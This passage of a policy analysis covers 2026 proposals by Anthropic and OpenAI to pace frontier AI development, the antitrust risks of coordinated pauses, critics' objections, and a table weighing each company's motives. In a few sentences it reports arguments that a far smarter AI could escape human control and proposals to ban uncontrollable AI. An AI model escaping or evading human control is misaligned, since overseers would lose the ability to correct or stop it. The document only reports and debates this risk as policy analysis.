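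Anthropic has since hardened its position. According to Quartz (2026), it said in June 2026 that state laws should stand unless Congress passed something at least as strict as its own proposal. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes both passages and agrees with them. A company that mainly wanted a single set of national rules or protection from lawsuits would have little reason to take these positions.

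AI companies and their executives have also funded both sides of the political debate over AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The group wants a light national framework in place of stricter state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own groups to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

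Brockman donated as an individual, so his donations do not strictly reflect OpenAI's policy. But he also co-signed the company's November proposal for limits on AI, so it is fair to ask whether his donations are consistent with it.

### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic's June framework would regulate models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would assess each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that Amodei wanted to go beyond a recent executive order by making tests mandatory. The framework would mainly restrict releases, so it would do little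 to slow development inside the companies.

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that at the beginning of 2026, Amodei still thought a slowdown was basically impossible because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. He publicly changed his position on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

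According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, an Anthropic co-founder considered regulating all American frontier companies the best way to pace AI development, because regulation would also bind unwilling companies. But laws take time, so he wanted the companies to start setting standards together in the meantime.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of this within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk's version would only delay releases. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected research to continue at the same speed and said companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

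OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules three days before Amodei's essay, according to Reuters. Altman then said the company would not wait for Congress before slowing down (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, backed a framework by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. He was also open to a Senate proposal that would require safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing. The article does not describe either proposal as a limit on the pace of development.

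On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment. Amodei later cited it as support for his idea of outside evaluators, but it contains nothing that would limit how fast companies develop AI.

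His second essay, on 30 November, proposed the strictest rules yet. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally, or releasing it (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). They would also have to give evaluators access, observe the 60-to-90-day waiting period, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Government agencies or licensed testers could block both training and release.

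Hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it became too much smarter than people, and that laboratories should therefore agree on common capability limits like those OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

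Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored a limit. The suggested measure, perplexity, is also hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has promised to publish its own perplexity figures, but outsiders cannot verify them.

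| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Main requirements | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Developers above thresholds for compute and company size | Outside tests, secure weights, incident reports | Government, with power to block a release |
| OpenAI, September | Developers of advanced models in the United States | Safeguards against catastrophic risks | Federal government |
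| Amodei, September | Frontier companies in democracies, later others | Inside evaluators, common standards and limits on pace | Governments, with voluntary action until laws pass |
| White House accord, September | The six signatories | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Nobody |
| Amodei, November | American frontier developers | Risk assessments, tests, evaluators, waiting period, safety thresholds | Agencies or licensed testers, with power to block training |
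| Altman and Brockman, November | Every frontier laboratory | Proof of safeguards before crossing each capability limit | Not stated |

Both November proposals would slow AI development, but Amodei would make that decision through law and OpenAI through an agreement among laboratories. This difference determines the companies' legal risk under competition law.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

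Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

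Good intentions might not make an agreement between companies legal. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because its worst risks would fall on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company could face years of litigation before a court decides. If customers proved that an illegal agreement had cost them $1 billion, they could claim $3 billion.

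In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme of this kind called coordinated pausing. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but none can be sure its rivals will stop. A contract to pause together would give them that assurance but create a serious legal problem. A middle option is for each company to sign separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still limit another's output. Inspections, penalties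 and duties to notify rivals make a pause more credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

A law avoids this problem because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Companies may also generally lobby for a law together. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that railways had not acted illegally by campaigning for laws, even though they meant to hurt the competing trucking industry. This protection covers lobbying but not private agreements, so AI companies could jointly lobby Congress for a waiting period but could not safely agree among themselves to observe one while the bill was pending.

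Amodei suggested government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions for some kinds of coordination, in an essay footnote quoted in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Elsewhere in the essay, he described the waiver as narrow and meant for certain conversations about safety. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

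Current and former competition officials were skeptical of the companies' request. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

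Much of this dispute arises because the two sides have different activities in mind. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats. Warning a rival about a new way to steal model weights is similar, and Kanter is probably right that it needs no waiver. But the 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or on release dates, so a waiver or a law would make a real difference to those agreements.

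The same distinction explains why OpenAI could say it needed no waiver. Lehane was talking about safety discussions with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had been going on for several weeks and apparently did not cover a general slowdown. OpenAI's November proposal goes further. If laboratories agreed among themselves on how capable their models may become, they would be limiting the quality of competing products, and OpenAI would need a waiver much more.

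Asianet Newsable describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff with a carve-out for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As described, the bill would not cover an agreement to slow AI development.

On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The complaint contains no leaked documents (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

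This argument is weak because companies can respond to each other in public without agreeing on anything. Altman clearly promised to match Anthropic in admitting evaluators, but doing so does not limit output. The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if they could show that the companies had promised each other specific delays. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, and it gives companies that want a slowdown another reason to ask for a law instead.

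### Critics of the requests

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* compares the September plan with the trade associations that General Electric president Gerard Swope promoted during the Great Depression to keep prices high. It argues that inspections of AI companies would serve the same purpose as the published freight rates that railway companies once lobbied for, which let them see when a rival was undercutting them. AI companies lose money because each has to keep up with the others' spending on training, and a slowdown would let them all spend less without being overtaken.

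The proposals do not closely resemble a price cartel, because they do not limit sales of existing models and most exempt small developers. An analysis in Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

The point about training costs is harder to answer, because the cigarette companies profited from a similar limit on advertising. The railway comparison is also partly right, since any agreement needs a way to detect cheating, whether it protects the public or raises prices. Governments can reduce the danger by having inspectors check compute and safety but keep prices, customers and release dates confidential. A law passed in public would carry less of this risk than an exemption that let the companies settle the terms privately.

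David Sacks objects that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down whenever they like. Legally he is right, because a company that decides alone has made no agreement. The companies reply that a lone pause would only change who is in front. This is convincing for a long pause but less so for a short one. A company three months ahead could pause for a month and still be first, so a leader that says it can do nothing alone is exaggerating. But delays by Anthropic and OpenAI cannot slow Google, Meta or xAI.

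Others, including the political communication scholar David Karpf, object that AI executives are the wrong people to decide how fast the technology should advance, because they have large financial interests, were not elected, and often control the evidence. The American Conservative adds that METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, has received money from Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also says Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties don't show that either evaluator has been lenient, but people would accept their findings more readily if a public body chose and paid them.

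Executives can propose a rule without making the final decision on it. Under Amodei's November plan, Congress would write the law and an agency could overrule his company. Altman says society must decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but OpenAI's proposal would let laboratories set the first limits, so Karpf's objection applies most directly to that proposal.

Handing the decision to officials has its own risks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, that Amodei ignores the problem of controlling the people who would control AI. Amodei did ask for safeguards against political favouritism in the June essay, and he wanted officials to have the power to block models only over the four dangers, but he did not explain how the safeguards would work.

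Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think the proposals are too weak. According to Common Dreams, their bill would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If such a system would probably kill or subjugate people, delaying it by a few months would help little. thezvi is also unsure that Amodei's tests would achieve much. The major laboratories already test their models, so legally requiring tests adds little unless someone independent decides what counts as failure. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate policy for its own decisions.

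The best argument for a weaker law is that it could pass sooner and would create things a ban also needs, such as inspectors and reliable records of computing power. Politics favours this approach only slightly, because either law would need the votes of dozens of Republicans or a change of mind by President Trump, who rejected a slowdown in September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November midterms. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A weak law would also do harm if it convinced legislators that they had dealt with the problem.

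### Applying the tests of motive

The four explanations for why a company might want its industry slowed can now be compared with what each of the five companies has given up, whom its preferred rule would burden, and which details it has lobbied for.

| | Escaping a race | Raising prices or cutting costs | Burdening rivals | Avoiding something worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | For: delayed training alone and wants officials able to block it. Against: the delay probably costs it little progress | For: a common limit could reduce training costs. Against: kept Mythos off the market for months | For: asks for steps it has already taken, and for tighter chip exports to China. Against: a waiting period may slow it most | For: sought a weaker SB 1047. Against: wants states free to go further and companies to stay liable |
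| **OpenAI** | For: paused training and will publish perplexity figures. Against: names no enforcer or penalty | For: prefers an agreement among laboratories. Against: asks for no limit on sales | For: suggests its own yardstick. Against: the leader would reach each limit first | For: opposed SB 1047 and long preferred federal rules. Against: now proposes limits on capability itself |
| **Google** | For: Hassabis supports pacing. Against: several releases that autumn, no delay comparable to its rivals' | For: would save on research. Against: has asked for no such limit | For: could bear compliance costs easily. Against: promotes no rule that clearly favours it | For: opposed SB 1047 and sought a federal override. Against: signed Europe's code |
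| **Meta** | For: its chief scientist signed the July letter. Against: the company has not asked for a binding slowdown | For: would save on research. Against: no sign that it seeks a limit | For: a rule for leaders only could help it catch up. Against: has not campaigned for one | For: signed a voluntary accord and funds friendly candidates. Against: refused Europe's code |
| **xAI** | For: Musk backed SB 1047 and the 2023 pause. Against: he founded xAI at the same time and expects research to continue | For: it loses money and would save. Against: has proposed no limit on spending | For: gains if the leaders slow down. Against: SB 1047 would have covered it too | For: signed the accord. Against: supported SB 1047 when most of the industry fought it |

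Anthropic has the strongest record of making sacrifices and supporting actual bills. This fits the explanation that it wants to escape a race, but the evidence is weaker than the company suggests. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" (The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*), but Lifland estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Holding back Mythos was probably a larger sacrifice, though it also kept rivals from learning from the model.

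Amodei also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both a sincere company in a race and a leader protecting its position would want that. He supports three bills that would restrict exports of chips and related technology, which could protect American security while weakening Chinese competitors. The waiting period is the best test of the two motives because it would probably burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals. If Congress took it up, the company could show its motive by defending a strict definition of a new model or by lobbying for exceptions that suited its own research.

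The timing of the proposals does little to explain them. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day of Amodei's second essay, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, and Reuters reported the same day that the company was planning an announcement about encryption. The Democrats' victory made a strict law more likely, which might explain the November proposal but not the June and September ones.

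A wish to avoid something worse fits OpenAI's record better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI resisted SB 1047 and accepted state rules only later. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, however, OpenAI has also paused training and evaluation, in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It complained that a laboratory that slows down cannot know whether others are doing the same, which is a reason to want both inspections and penalties. OpenAI has agreed to inspections, but its November proposal contains no penalties, and this is the main reason to doubt how binding it wants the limits to be.

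Google's position is less clear because it has said less. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Google's rivals were announcing delays. This is consistent with Hassabis's support for a common limit, since a company in a race has reason to keep going until everyone stops. But Google has so far given up little that outsiders can see by supporting one.

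Meta has not asked for a binding slowdown. A wish to avoid stricter rules would easily explain why it signed the accord, since voluntary controls are much less of a burden than a limit on research.

xAI is the clearest case of a company that could gain by supporting a slowdown of others. It trails the three leading developers, so a targeted rule could help it catch up, and a release delay would let it continue its own research. Musk's support for SB 1047 counts against a purely selfish reading, since that bill would have bound xAI and he had little to gain from defying the rest of the industry.
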